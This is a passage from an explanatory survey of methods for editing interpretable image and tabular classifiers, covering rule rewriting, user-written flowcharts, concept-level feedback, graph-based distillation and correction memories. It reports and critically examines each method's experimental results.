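where $t_{s,i}$ is 1 if concept $i$ is irrelevant in rule $s$, the concept's probability if its role is positive, and 1 minus that probability if its role is negative.

Suppose the rulebook for "zebra" contains "horse-shaped and striped" and "horse-shaped and on the savanna". For the horse in the blanket, the concept probabilities are 0.95 for "horse-shaped", 0.9 for "striped", 0.9 for "blanket" and 0.1 for "savanna". The first rule has a truth value of 0.855 and the second has 0.095. If the selector weights the rules 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of "zebra" is $0.684 + 0.019 = 0.70$.

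The user now changes the role of "blanket" in the first rule from irrelevant to negative. This multiplies the rule's truth by 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.09. For a real zebra with a "blanket" value of 0.05, the first rule's truth falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.81. But the second rule still ignores blankets, so a horse wearing one on the savanna could still be classified as a zebra. The user therefore has to check every rule for the class, not just the one that caused the mistake.

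A fixed rulebook also allows some guarantees before anyone uses the model. The model can answer "yes" only if at least one rule is true, so a program can check the whole rulebook for a property that will hold whatever the selector does. Debot and colleagues verified that their model of celebrity photographs never predicts wavy hair for someone it has detected as bald, because every rule for wavy hair either requires "not bald" or can never be true. The guarantee applies only when the model detects baldness, and its concept predictions on these photographs were 87% accurate.

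### How much the selector decides

The selector normally takes the image itself as input, so the model can use information that its concepts lack. On the celebrity photographs, the memory reasoner was right 63.2% of the time, close to an ordinary network's 65.3%, while four standard bottlenecks scored about 50%. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1. The memory reasoner still reached 94.7%, while the best standard bottleneck reached 77.6%.

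This extra accuracy comes from the unreadable part of the model. Debot and colleagues prove that, with three suitable rules, the model can reproduce any yes-or-no classifier, whatever concepts the model uses. One rule is empty and so always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. The selector picks the empty rule to answer "yes" and a rule that is false for the given input to answer "no", so the rules do not explain its answers.

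To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the positive examples for which the selector picks them. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role matches the example, 0.5 if it is irrelevant and 0 if it contradicts the example. The reward doesn't always prevent the problem. In a model that classifies restaurant reviews, the rulebooks for "negative" and "positive" each contain an empty rule and rules that can never be true because they require the food to be both good and bad. Because the empty rule allows the model to call any review positive, no check could prove that it never does so for a certain kind of review.

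Some of the meaningful rules also overlap. A review with bad food, poor service and no mention of noise or atmosphere satisfies both a rule for "negative" and a rule for "positive", so the selector determines the answer.

The selector also limits what an edit can achieve. Debot and colleagues suggest that a user could remove a bias by making a concept irrelevant in the rules. But even if the rules ignore gender, the selector still receives the person's photograph and may choose different rules for women and men.

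### When a program adds the rules

Debot and colleagues report that rule interventions allow human experts to improve what the model has learned, but no experts took part in the experiment. In the digit-addition task, the researchers limited the model to nine rules per sum, too few to learn all the correct ones, so it merged cases. One rule for a sum of 3 covered both $1 + 2$ and $3 + 0$ by treating four digit concepts as irrelevant and requiring all the others to be absent. That rule also holds for $1 + 0$ and $3 + 2$, which do not sum to 3, so the selector had to avoid it for those pairs.

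After 300 rounds of training, a program compared the learned rules with the true ones and added all but one of the missing rules. The model then trained for 100 more rounds, during which it started using the added rules and corrected its own. For example, once it had a separate rule for $1 + 2$, the merged rule became a rule for $3 + 0$ alone. This happened in every run, so the model can make good use of correct rules, but an expert would seldom have a complete list to compare the learned rules with.

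A second experiment, on the restaurant reviews, used imperfect rules that a decision tree had learned from the data. With only the tree's rules, the memory reasoner was more accurate than the tree because of the selector. It was even more accurate when it could learn 15 rules of its own, but adding the tree's rules to those made no clear difference. None of these experiments tested the other kind of edit, changing a concept's role in an existing rule.

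*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses rules to predict concepts too. The model predicts a few concepts directly from the image and derives the others from them, so correcting one concept can change those that depend on it. People can edit the rules and the links between concepts during training. According to the paper, this is especially useful when data are scarce.

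### Steering a tree and reprogramming an agent

Concept logic trees (2024) pass the concept values to a soft decision tree. At each node, a weighted sum of the concepts determines the probability of going left or right, and each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. An expert can query the tree and impose first-order rules on it, as with a logic tensor network. Concept logic trees add a predicate for the path an image takes through the tree.

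The researchers edited a tree that recognizes 20 kinds of object so that its first node would separate animals from everything else. They defined animals by parts such as beaks, tails and ears, wrote rules that sent animals left and vehicles and indoor objects right, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy changed little. Similar rules, which the researchers also wrote themselves, improved the accuracy of a tree that sorts monuments into four architectural styles, although that dataset has only about 1,500 photographs.

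In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) edit a model's rules without retraining it. Their networks are built from units that behave like "and" and "or", and they learn policies, which determine what an agent does in each situation. If the best policy involves no randomness, a program rounds all the weights to $-6$, 0 or 6. The network is then equivalent to a logic program, and either can be translated into the other. One agent learned to walk down a corridor and open three doors. The researchers then changed the task so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and use its door-opening action there. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed at the new one. Baugh and colleagues edited one rule, added another and turned the program back into a network, which finished in the fewest possible steps. Rounding can make a policy worse because it turns weights as different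 as 0.76 and 4.33 into 6. It spoiled only one of 26 successful corridor runs, but in blackjack the extracted program won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the original network.

### Letting people write the rules

In all these experiments, researchers or programs made the edits. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked other people to do it, using tables of data instead of images. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

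In an initial study, 14 students wrote rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most students preferred rules that made sense to them, even when a rule supplied by the researchers was more accurate. They found it hard to choose thresholds, such as the age or blood pressure at which a prediction should change. Many also got stuck after several rounds of edits and wanted suggestions that would keep the core of their rule.

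The resulting system, CoExplain, shows a model as a flowchart. Each box tests one attribute against a threshold, and users can add, delete or change boxes. The program then builds a neural network with the same structure:

- A test such as $x \geq \tau$ becomes two neurons, $\sigma(x - \tau)$ for "true" and $\sigma(\tau - x)$ for "false", where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1.
- Two tests in a row become an "and", computed as $\max(0,\, p + q - 1)$.
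- Several paths to the same answer become an "or", which adds up their values and stops at 1.

This conversion, which Chen and colleagues describe as exact, is exact only if each test outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a user writes that a house is expensive if its living area is at least 2 (in thousands of square feet) or, failing that, if its quality grade is at least 8. By this rule, a house with an area of 1.5 and a grade of 7 is cheap. In the smooth network, "area below 2" has a value of 0.62 and "grade below 8" has 0.73, so "cheap" gets $0.62 + 0.73 - 1 = 0.35$. "Expensive" gets 0.38 from the area test alone, so the network labels the house expensive. A steeper S-shaped function would fix this case.

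The network form makes it possible to improve the user's rule by training it on data. The cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. The bolder option retrains the whole network, including spare neurons that start with weights of zero, and fits a new flowchart to the result. It minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{behavior}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{topology}}$$

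The first term measures errors on the data, the second measures disagreement with the predictions of the user's flowchart, and the third counts the insertions, deletions and changes that separate the two flowcharts. Users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with sliders. The proposed flowchart appears next to their own, and they can accept all or part of it.

### Forty-three people and three interfaces

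For the main study, Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list and randomly assigned them to three groups. Fifteen could only read the model's flowchart, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's proposals. All worked on the same three prediction tasks, each with four or five attributes.

To create a disagreement between the AI and the participants' guideline, the researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the AI on one part and taught participants a rule derived from the other. In each of 20 cases per task, participants guessed the AI's prediction without the flowchart and again with it, then saw the prediction and the right answer. People in the two editing groups could also revise the rules along the way.

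| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's income prediction guessed, without and with flowchart | 66.6%, 77.1% | 80.6%, 87.5% | 81.4%, 91.9% |
| AI's house price prediction guessed | 61.6%, 61.9% | 82.5%, 89.6% | 80.6%, 87.6% |
| AI's heart disease prediction guessed | 60.5%, 74.4% | 89.2%, 92.8% | 84.4%, 93.9% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data the AI first learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
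| Accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final flowchart from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Time spent editing | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Self-rated understanding of the AI's decisions (−3 to 3) | 0.31 | 1.69 | 1.36 |

People who could edit the rules were much better at predicting the AI. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they have produced better than what they have only read. The study's design can't isolate that effect because the groups predicted different models. The readers faced an AI that contradicted the guideline they had just learned, while the editors had usually changed their AI to follow the guideline closely. A fourth group that only read a flowchart matching the guideline would have shown how much the editing itself contributed.

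The accuracy figures show a trade. Editing by hand gained 22 points on the guideline's kind of data and lost 19 on the kind the AI had learned from. Averaged over the two, the model went from 64.2% to 65.6%, hardly an improvement. With CoExplain's proposals the average was 72.8%, so the combination of a person's rule and training on data did better than either alone. (The overall effect of the interface on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant, although it differed strongly between tasks.)

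Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's proposed changes. The proposals may have been good, but some participants seem to have deferred to them. One kept trying to use a house's age, saw the system remove it each time and decided to "just follow the AI and see". Another said, "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line. I can trust AI's prediction." The AI's agreement with a rule the user has just written is a poor reason to trust the AI, since it and the rule can both be wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can reinforce a user's mistaken reasoning.

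They also estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need 148 labeled cases to match CoExplain's average result on the heart disease task, or about 16 minutes of work at 6.6 seconds per label. The labels in this comparison came from the guideline rule, not from human labelers.

### The costs of rewriting a rule

Chen and colleagues limited their flowcharts to four levels so that participants could cope with them. Rules built from image concepts can be far longer. In the memory reasoner's bird model, the rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 features to be present and the other 93 to be absent. A birder could find an error in the 19, but few people would read through the 93 that must be absent, or foresee what removing one would do.

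An edit can also break cases that the user never considered. With "not wearing a blanket" in the rule, the model would miss a zebra that a vet had wrapped in a blanket. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) describes a method that changes how a network processes a concept, using as little as one example. The change also applies to classes the user didn't have in mind, which is useful unless one of them depends on the concept. For instance, making a classifier ignore snow would be a mistake if snow is essential for recognizing another class.

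Overall accuracy can hide such damage. If an edit affects 2% of cases and lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents GAM Changer, an editor for interpretable models, found that measuring accuracy on the affected cases shows an edit's effect more clearly. One participant in its user study worried that the tool made editing too easy. *FROTE* (2022) edits models through users' Boolean rules while trying to preserve accuracy on the rest of the data. It recommends comparing the model before and after the edit to check for unintended bias, and suggests that colleagues could review a set of rules more easily than they could check labelers' consistency.

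Even a correct rule fails if the system detects its concepts wrongly, and longer rules are more likely to fail this way. The memory reasoner detected bird concepts with 86% accuracy on average, so if errors were independent, it would get all the conditions in a ten-concept rule right only 22% of the time. The participants in Chen and colleagues' study didn't have this problem because they were given ages and cholesterol levels as recorded numbers.

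A user who sees a wrong answer therefore needs to know whether the rule or a concept is at fault before rewriting anything. One way to find out is to evaluate the rule on both the true concept labels and the model's predictions. The paper on concept logic trees reports this comparison for the rule its model satisfied least, which involved more than five concepts. The rule's truth value was 0.77 on the model's predictions but 0.9999 on the training labels. The paper concludes that the rule was sound and that the model needed to get better at detecting the concepts and the class.

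## Retraining a network from a user's corrections

Most neural networks have no rule that a user could rewrite, and correcting a concept value fixes only one answer. Koh and colleagues ended their 2020 paper on concept bottleneck models by asking how a model could learn from corrections and avoid similar mistakes. One way is to retrain the network on the corrections, as ProtoPDebug does with the patches that users reject. Retraining has to correct the mistake on images the user hasn't seen, without changing answers that were already right.

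### Why a heat map isn't enough

In explanatory interactive learning, a model shows a person its answer and an explanation, and the person can correct either one. The model is then trained on the correction. Correcting the explanation matters most when the answer is right for the wrong reason, because the model then learns nothing new from the correct label.

The explanation is often a heat map, on which the user marks the areas that the model should or shouldn't use. This works if the shortcut occupies a separate area of the image, such as a colored spot in one corner, but not if the shortcut is the color of the object itself.

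ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows the problem. Each digit has its own color in the training images, but not in the test images. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on the test images. It mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the color of the training nines. The heat map highlighted the zero, which is the right place to look, so a user would have nothing to correct. A mask that hid the color would also hide the shape, since both occupy the same pixels.

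### Scenes with a planted shortcut

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset to study this problem. They named it CLEVR-Hans after CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The smaller version has three classes:

| Class | What every scene contains | Shortcut in the training images |
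|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images with the same shortcut, and 750 test images without it. In the test images, the large cube can be any color and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that does well on the validation images and badly on the test images is probably using the shortcuts. The larger version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts, and some of its rules involve the objects' positions.

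### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Stammer and colleagues' model has two parts. The first, Slot Attention, separates a scene into objects and predicts the properties of each, such as size, shape, material and color. The researchers used a version that had already learned these properties from labeled CLEVR scenes. The second part, a Set Transformer, predicts the scene's class from the list of objects, regardless of their order. The model resembles a concept bottleneck with a separate set of concepts for each object.

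To find out which properties led to an answer, the program uses integrated gradients. Write $z_j$ for the value of property $j$ and $g$ for the score of a class. The importance of the property is

$$\text{IG}_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

This raises all the properties together from zero to their actual values and averages how strongly the score responds to property $j$ along the way. Suppose the score for class 1 is $0.4\,c + 0.8\,c\,r$, where $c$ is "cube" and $r$ is "gray", and the object is a gray cube, so $c = r = 1$. The derivative for "cube" is $0.4 + 0.8\alpha$, which averages 0.8, and the derivative for "gray" is $0.8\alpha$, which averages 0.4. These importances add up to the full score of 1.2.

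The user can now reject "gray" without rejecting the cube. In principle, feedback can be a first-order rule, such as one requiring every scene in class 1 to contain a large cube. In practice, the program uses a table that marks each property of each object with a 1 if the property should matter and a 0 if it shouldn't. A user can fill in the table for one image, or write a rule that fills it in for a whole class or the whole dataset.

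Training then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lambda \sum_i r(A^v_i, \hat{e}^h_i) + (1-\lambda) \sum_i r(A^s_i, \hat{e}^g_i)$$

For image $i$, $A^v_i$ is the user's mask over the pixels and $\hat{e}^h_i$ is the model's heat map. $A^s_i$ is the user's table of properties, and $\hat{e}^g_i$ holds the importance the model gives each one. The function $r$ measures the mismatch, using the mean squared error in the main experiments, and $\lambda$ balances the two kinds of feedback. For the gray cube, the user's table has 1 for "cube" and 0 for "gray", so the penalty is $(0.2^2 + 0.4^2)/2 = 0.1$. If training changes the score to $0.9\,c + 0.1\,c\,r$, the importances become 0.95 and 0.05 and the penalty falls to 0.0025. The network still gives the gray cube a high score, but a red cube now scores 0.9 instead of 0.4.

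### What the feedback achieved

The table gives accuracy on images with and without the shortcuts. The ordinary network received feedback on its heat maps, and the object-based model received feedback on properties.

| Model | Three classes, with shortcuts | Three classes, without | Seven classes, with shortcuts | Seven classes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
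| Ordinary network, heat-map feedback | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Object-based model, property feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

With three classes, heat-map feedback made the network focus on the right objects but barely improved its accuracy, while property feedback raised accuracy by almost 10 points. The remaining errors seem to come mostly from Slot Attention, because the revised model was nearly perfect when the researchers gave it the objects' true properties.

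On the seven-class version of the dataset, heat-map feedback gained 4.8 points and property feedback gained 4.0, although the object-based model, which received the property feedback, had less room to improve. Stammer and colleagues' conclusion that heat-map feedback fails on this dataset is therefore too strong for that version. Much of the object-based model's final advantage also comes from its design, since it was 11 points ahead on the three-class test before anyone corrected it.

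In these experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of people. It outlined the relevant objects for the ordinary network and supplied the true class rules for the object-based model. A user who could state the complete rule for every class would have little need for a network to learn it, so the gain of almost 10 points is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical user could achieve.

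A second test used a more realistic correction, a single rule that "gray" should never matter in any image. The researchers used a different penalty that applies only to properties marked as wrong, so the user doesn't have to know the right reasons. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two, which have nothing to do with gray, must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. One possible reason is that the original model seldom predicted class 1 when the cube wasn't gray, and the corrected model predicted it too often. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points in overall accuracy.

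A broader rule, such as "never use color", would remove the shortcut in class 1 but also make class 3 impossible to learn, because that class is defined by a blue sphere and a yellow one.

A narrow rule such as "never gray" has a different weakness, because the network can satisfy it while still depending on the cube being gray. Integrated gradients multiply by a property's value, so an absent property has an importance of zero. Suppose the network lowers the score for class 1 whenever the cube is any color except gray. For a gray cube, the values for all the other colors are zero, so the explanation omits color and the rule is satisfied. Testing the network on cubes of other colors would reveal the dependence, as the unconfounded test images do here, but a user with real data may not have such images.

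### Drawing a class as a graph

The properties in CLEVR are known in advance, but most photographs come without a list of their properties. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*, an anonymous manuscript, describes an interface that finds visual concepts in a trained classifier and lets a person edit them. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, also aim to let people guide a network directly when its decisions are wrong.

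The interface represents each class as a structural concept graph. The nodes are the four visual concepts that matter most to the network, such as a bus's windows or front grille, and the edges describe how they relate in space. A correction takes five steps:

1. For each class of interest, a program collects 50 to 100 images, cuts them into segments and groups segments with similar representations. Each group is a concept. The program ranks the concepts by how much they affect the class's score.
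2. A graph network learns to imitate the original network. For each image, it receives one graph per class, showing which of the class's four concepts appear in the image and how they are arranged. It also learns how much each relation matters, which determines the edges that the user sees.
3. The user looks at the graph for a class and replaces concepts or changes edges.
4. The program rebuilds the graphs of all the training images to match and trains a new graph network on them with the true labels.
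5. The original network learns from the new graph network.

In the manuscript's main example, the graph for "school bus" includes a patch of foliage, probably because many buses in the training photographs stood in front of trees. It also includes a wheel, which is part of the bus but doesn't distinguish it from an ambulance. The user can replace both with better concepts from a pool of lower-ranked ones. An edge can be wrong even when both its concepts are right. For example, a cheetah's tail may often be in the same position relative to its body in the training photographs, even though cheetahs can move their tails.

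For each class, the user edits one graph of four nodes, and the program applies the change to every image. However, the user can choose only from concepts that the program found, so they can't add a feature that the network never represented as a separate group of segments.

### Transferring only the edited part

The last step uses distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student starts as a copy of the original network and has two teachers. The graph network covers only the classes that the user edited, so a frozen copy of the original network is the teacher for the rest.

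Let $S_I$ be the set of edited classes, $p^{(1)}$ the graph network's probabilities and $p^{(2)}$ the original network's. The target for class $c$ is

$$\hat{p}_c = \begin{cases} P_r\, p^{(1)}_c & \text{if } c \in S_I \\ p^{(2)}_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } P_r = \sum_{c \in S_I} p^{(2)}_c$$

The original network therefore sets the total probability of the edited classes, and the graph network determines how it is divided among them. Suppose the original network gives a photograph of a school bus 0.3 for "school bus", 0.4 for "fire engine" and 0.1 for "ambulance", with 0.2 left for all other classes. The graph network gives the three vehicles 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1. Multiplying these by $P_r$, which is 0.8, gives targets of 0.6, 0.12 and 0.08, and the other classes keep their 0.2. If the original network had instead given 0.9 to "barn", the targets could hardly correct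 it, because the three vehicles would share at most 0.1.

The training loss also includes the true labels, which can correct such cases. But this means the student gets 100 more rounds of ordinary training along with the user's edits, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### A minute of editing per class

On six small classification tasks, the researchers found the classes the network most often confused and had people edit the graphs for those classes. The table gives accuracy before and after these edits.

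| Task | Classes edited | Edited classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 of 12 | 88.3% to 91.6% | 93.1% to 93.6% |
| Cars | 2 of 10 | 83.3% to 91.7% | 86.3% to 88.3% |
| Monkeys | 3 of 10 | 78.8% to 85.0% | 90.0% to 93.6% |
| Flowers | 3 of 10 | 78.9% to 85.8% | 82.4% to 85.6% |
| Fashion products | 3 of 6 | 61.7% to 67.1% | 73.8% to 74.4% |
| Buildings | 3 of 17 | 47.8% to 57.8% | 53.7% to 54.5% |

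The manuscript emphasizes that overall accuracy never fell, but some of the classes that nobody edited probably got worse. Assuming every class had the same number of test images, accuracy on the three unedited fashion classes fell from about 86% to 82%. On the same assumption, accuracy on the unedited monkey classes rose by about 2.5 points. Nobody had changed the graphs for those classes, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

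The larger test used GoogLeNet and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. People with a background in machine learning edited the graphs for the vehicle classes, and accuracy on vehicles rose from 68.8% to 72.3%. With edits from 22 students who had no particular training in the field, vehicle accuracy rose to 71.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 69.8% in both cases. For 13 kinds of mammal, the manuscript's text reports a gain of 2 points, but its table repeats the figures from the cat task, so the vehicle results are more reliable.

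The students first answered practice questions that taught them how to choose good concepts and edges. They then used a web page that showed the network's four concepts for a class along with 21 alternatives. They chose the best four, then decided whether to change any edges. Each student received $10. The manuscript doesn't explain how 22 people's choices were combined into one set of graphs.

Inspecting and correcting a graph took about a minute per class. Training the graph network took about an hour and distillation took two more, so a user would wait hours to see the effect of a correction.

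Real people made these edits, which is rare among methods in this field. But the experiments lack a control that runs the same training with unedited or randomly edited graphs, so it isn't clear how much of the 3.5-point gain on vehicles came from what the editors knew about vehicles.

### Changing an edge and teaching a new object

In a test of edges, the researchers trained a network on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each kind always in the same pose. The test images showed every kind in all three poses. The graphs contained sensible concepts, but the edges, which represent spatial relations between concepts, caused most of the mistakes. The users therefore deleted every edge, and accuracy improved after distillation. The researchers acknowledge that deleting every edge may be too extreme in general, since the arrangement of parts often helps identify an object. It made sense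 here because they had planted a bias that affected almost every relation.

The interface can also teach a network a class it has no training images for, which is called zero-shot learning. The researchers trained ResNet18 on eight computer-drawn objects, named A to H, each built from simple parts such as balls and cylinders. They described three new objects, I, J and K, that arranged the same parts in new ways. To make a training graph for object I, the program took one part each from graphs of A, E and G and copied the spatial relations from D. The graph network learned all 11 objects from real and assembled graphs, and ResNet18 learned from the graph network using only images of the first eight.

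The original ResNet18 could not identify the new objects, but after distillation it could. It had never received an image of them, so it must have learned from the small probabilities that the graph network assigned to I, J and K for images of the other objects. The result is striking, but the setting was unusually favorable because every new object consisted of familiar parts. According to the manuscript, the method has difficulty when a new class contains unfamiliar parts. For example, a person might be able to use the available concepts to teach a network trained on horses and tigers to recognize a zebra, but teaching it to recognize an octopus would be much harder.

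An interface from 2026, *INFICOND* (Huang et al., 2026), likewise uses concept-based distillation to let people fine-tune a model without writing code.

### Leaving the choice of concepts to a program

Four of the researchers behind the 2024 interface later worked on CBM-HNMU, a system that needs no human editor (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Intervening in Black Box*). CBM-HNMU starts with the classes a network most often confuses. ChatGPT-3.5 writes a list of concepts, and CLIP measures how well each one matches the image regions the network uses. The system then trains a single layer of weights to imitate the network on the confused classes. For each class, it finds the concepts that did most to lower the score of a right answer or raise the score of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero. Partial distillation transfers the change to the original network, using the same division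 of probability as the human-network interface.

Xiong and colleagues tested six networks on up to five datasets, and accuracy rose every time, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. On two of the networks and three datasets, they also tried removing random concepts. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over the original networks, compared with 0.7 for the concepts they had chosen. So about two-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on removing the right concepts. Some of it may come from the distillation, which uses validation images that the original network had not trained on. The human-network interface may well benefit from a similar effect.

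People took part only afterwards, when thirty paid volunteers looked at images of the confused classes and rated whether each removed concept was a cue for the right class, the wrong class, or both. The average rating was above the midpoint for all three. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts mislead people as well as the network, but the volunteers didn't rate any concepts that the program had kept, so the ratings have no baseline.

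The list of concepts would be worth checking beforehand. In one example, the network mistakes a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the program removes the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, and neither flower has one. Xiong and colleagues match this concept to an image region whose importance to the network did fall, from 0.11 to 0.05, and the answer became correct. The program may have found a real source of confusion, but someone who relied on the concept's name would misunderstand the repair. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce unsuitable concepts and suggest checking them by hand.

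### Remembering corrections instead of retraining

A concept bottleneck model can reuse corrections without changing its weights. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores each correction with the representation of the image it was made for. For each new image, the program finds the most similar image in the memory and applies the stored correction if the distance between the two is below a threshold.

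Suppose a birder sets "striped chest" to 1 for a photograph with the representation $(2.0, 1.0)$, and the distance threshold is 0.5. A new photograph at $(2.3, 1.2)$ is 0.36 away, so the model sets "striped chest" to 1 there too. Another at $(2.6, 1.5)$ is 0.78 away, so the model uses its own prediction. The program chooses the largest threshold at which reusing corrections doesn't lower accuracy on the training images.

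If a new image is close to several earlier mistakes in the memory, the program flags it for a person to check. On ordinary bird photographs, this found mistakes about as well as flagging answers in which the model had little confidence. It did better when the training photographs had a colored patch that gave away the species, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77. Both methods could draw on a few examples without this shortcut, but the memory-based method used them more effectively.

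Steinmann and colleagues compared the memory with fine-tuning the model on the same images. In the digit tasks, the model had to identify a digit and then classify it as odd or even.

| Test | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with a color shortcut in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

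Fine-tuning worked much better on the colored digits, where the model had to unlearn a shortcut that affected many images. The memory worked better when the model had seen too few 9s. It made no difference on ordinary handwritten digits, where the model was already right 97.7% of the time and its few mistakes had little in common.

On the bird photographs, the memory applied a correction to fewer than 1% of the images that the model already classified correctly, but it missed 87% of the mistakes. Where it applied a correction, accuracy rose from 5% to 89%. On the colored digits, it missed 73% of the mistakes.

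The bird test was also fairly easy. The memory contained corrections for the original test photographs, and the new images were blurred, recolored or otherwise altered copies of them, so the model was often reusing a correction for the same picture. The digit tests are more informative because they used different images. In all the tests, a program supplied the corrections from the dataset's labels.

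### What each method needs and what it can damage

| Method | What the user provides | What changes | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing reasons | Properties that should or shouldn't matter | The weights that turn properties into classes | Classes for which a forbidden property matters |
| Human-network interface | One edited graph per class | The original network's weights | Classes that nobody edited |
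| CBM-HNMU | Nothing | The original network's weights | Useful concepts that the program removes |
| Memory of corrections | The right concept values for single images | The contents of the memory | Similar images, if a correction is wrong or doesn't apply |

Using the memory requires the simplest kind of knowledge. A birder, for example, only has to recognize a striped chest in one photograph. Editing a graph or forbidding a property requires judging what should matter for a whole class, and a mistake in that judgment affects every image of the class.

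Matching images by similarity can apply a correction to the wrong image, because the memory compares images as the network represents them. If the network represents two birds similarly because both are sitting on a branch, a correction to the chest of one could spread to the other. Steinmann and colleagues found that corrections became somewhat less accurate as the memory grew, since more new images fell within range of an entry that didn't suit them. They also warn that a malicious user could store false corrections.

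Such an entry is at least easy to remove, because a user can find it by reading through the memory, and deleting it restores the earlier behavior exactly. With a retrained network, going back to an earlier copy also undoes every correction made since.

Retraining also requires a check that the network's reasons have changed, not just its answers. On the three-class scenes, property feedback reduced the difference between the model's importances and the correct ones by 73%. This is direct evidence of such a change, although the penalty trained the model to reduce that same difference. The evaluation of the human-network interface mainly measured accuracy. Extracting a new "school bus" graph from the corrected network would show whether foliage had disappeared from it, much as Ghosh and colleagues extracted new formulas after removing a background shortcut. Testing the network on buses pasted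 onto other backgrounds would be stronger, because that test doesn't depend on the method that suggested the correction.

Steinmann and colleagues see fine-tuning and the memory as complementary. For instance, a hospital could store its doctors' corrections in a memory, where a colleague can review them and delete the bad ones. It could then retrain the network only on the corrections that have proved right for later patients.

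## What happens when real people intervene

A hospital that stores its doctors' corrections depends on the doctors to notice mistakes and correct them properly. Most experiments skip this step by simulating the interventions. In the "Clinician Intervention" experiment in *NeRD* (2026), a program made the corrections and no clinician took part. The program picked the 73 test cases in which the model had made a wrong diagnosis and at least one concept error, then replaced the wrong concepts with the true labels. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. In a clinic, nobody could select cases this way without already knowing the right diagnoses.

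*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) calls its simulated corrections an "oracle analysis" because they assume someone knows which concepts are wrong. It recommends testing the method with radiologists who choose what to review.

A real user may overlook a wrong concept, change a correct one or never use the controls. Two groups of researchers have studied people who could change the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Two other studies from 2026, one on a self-driving car and one on user feedback, measured understanding and trust, but their participants couldn't change how the model made its decisions.

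### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Human-AI team accuracy is how often a person's final answer is right with the AI's help. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the system in a questionnaire. Understanding is how well they can explain or predict what the system does.

Suppose a model sorts ten birds into two species and gets eight right. Ann accepts every answer and scores 80%. Ben overrules only the two wrong answers and scores 100%. Cara overrules only two of the right answers and scores 60%. Ben and Cara both agree with the model 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, but only Ben's reliance is calibrated. To tell them apart, one has to measure agreement separately on the model's right and wrong answers.

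*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) lists several ways to measure trust: questionnaires, how often users agree with the system, how often they agree with its wrong answers, and how accurate they think it is. Only agreement with wrong answers shows over-trust directly, and even then a user may have made the same mistake independently.

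*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found only five studies that measured three outcomes at once: performance, attitudes such as trust, and decisions to accept or reject advice. Without all three, it is hard to tell why a human-AI team did well or badly.

### Emails and sparrows

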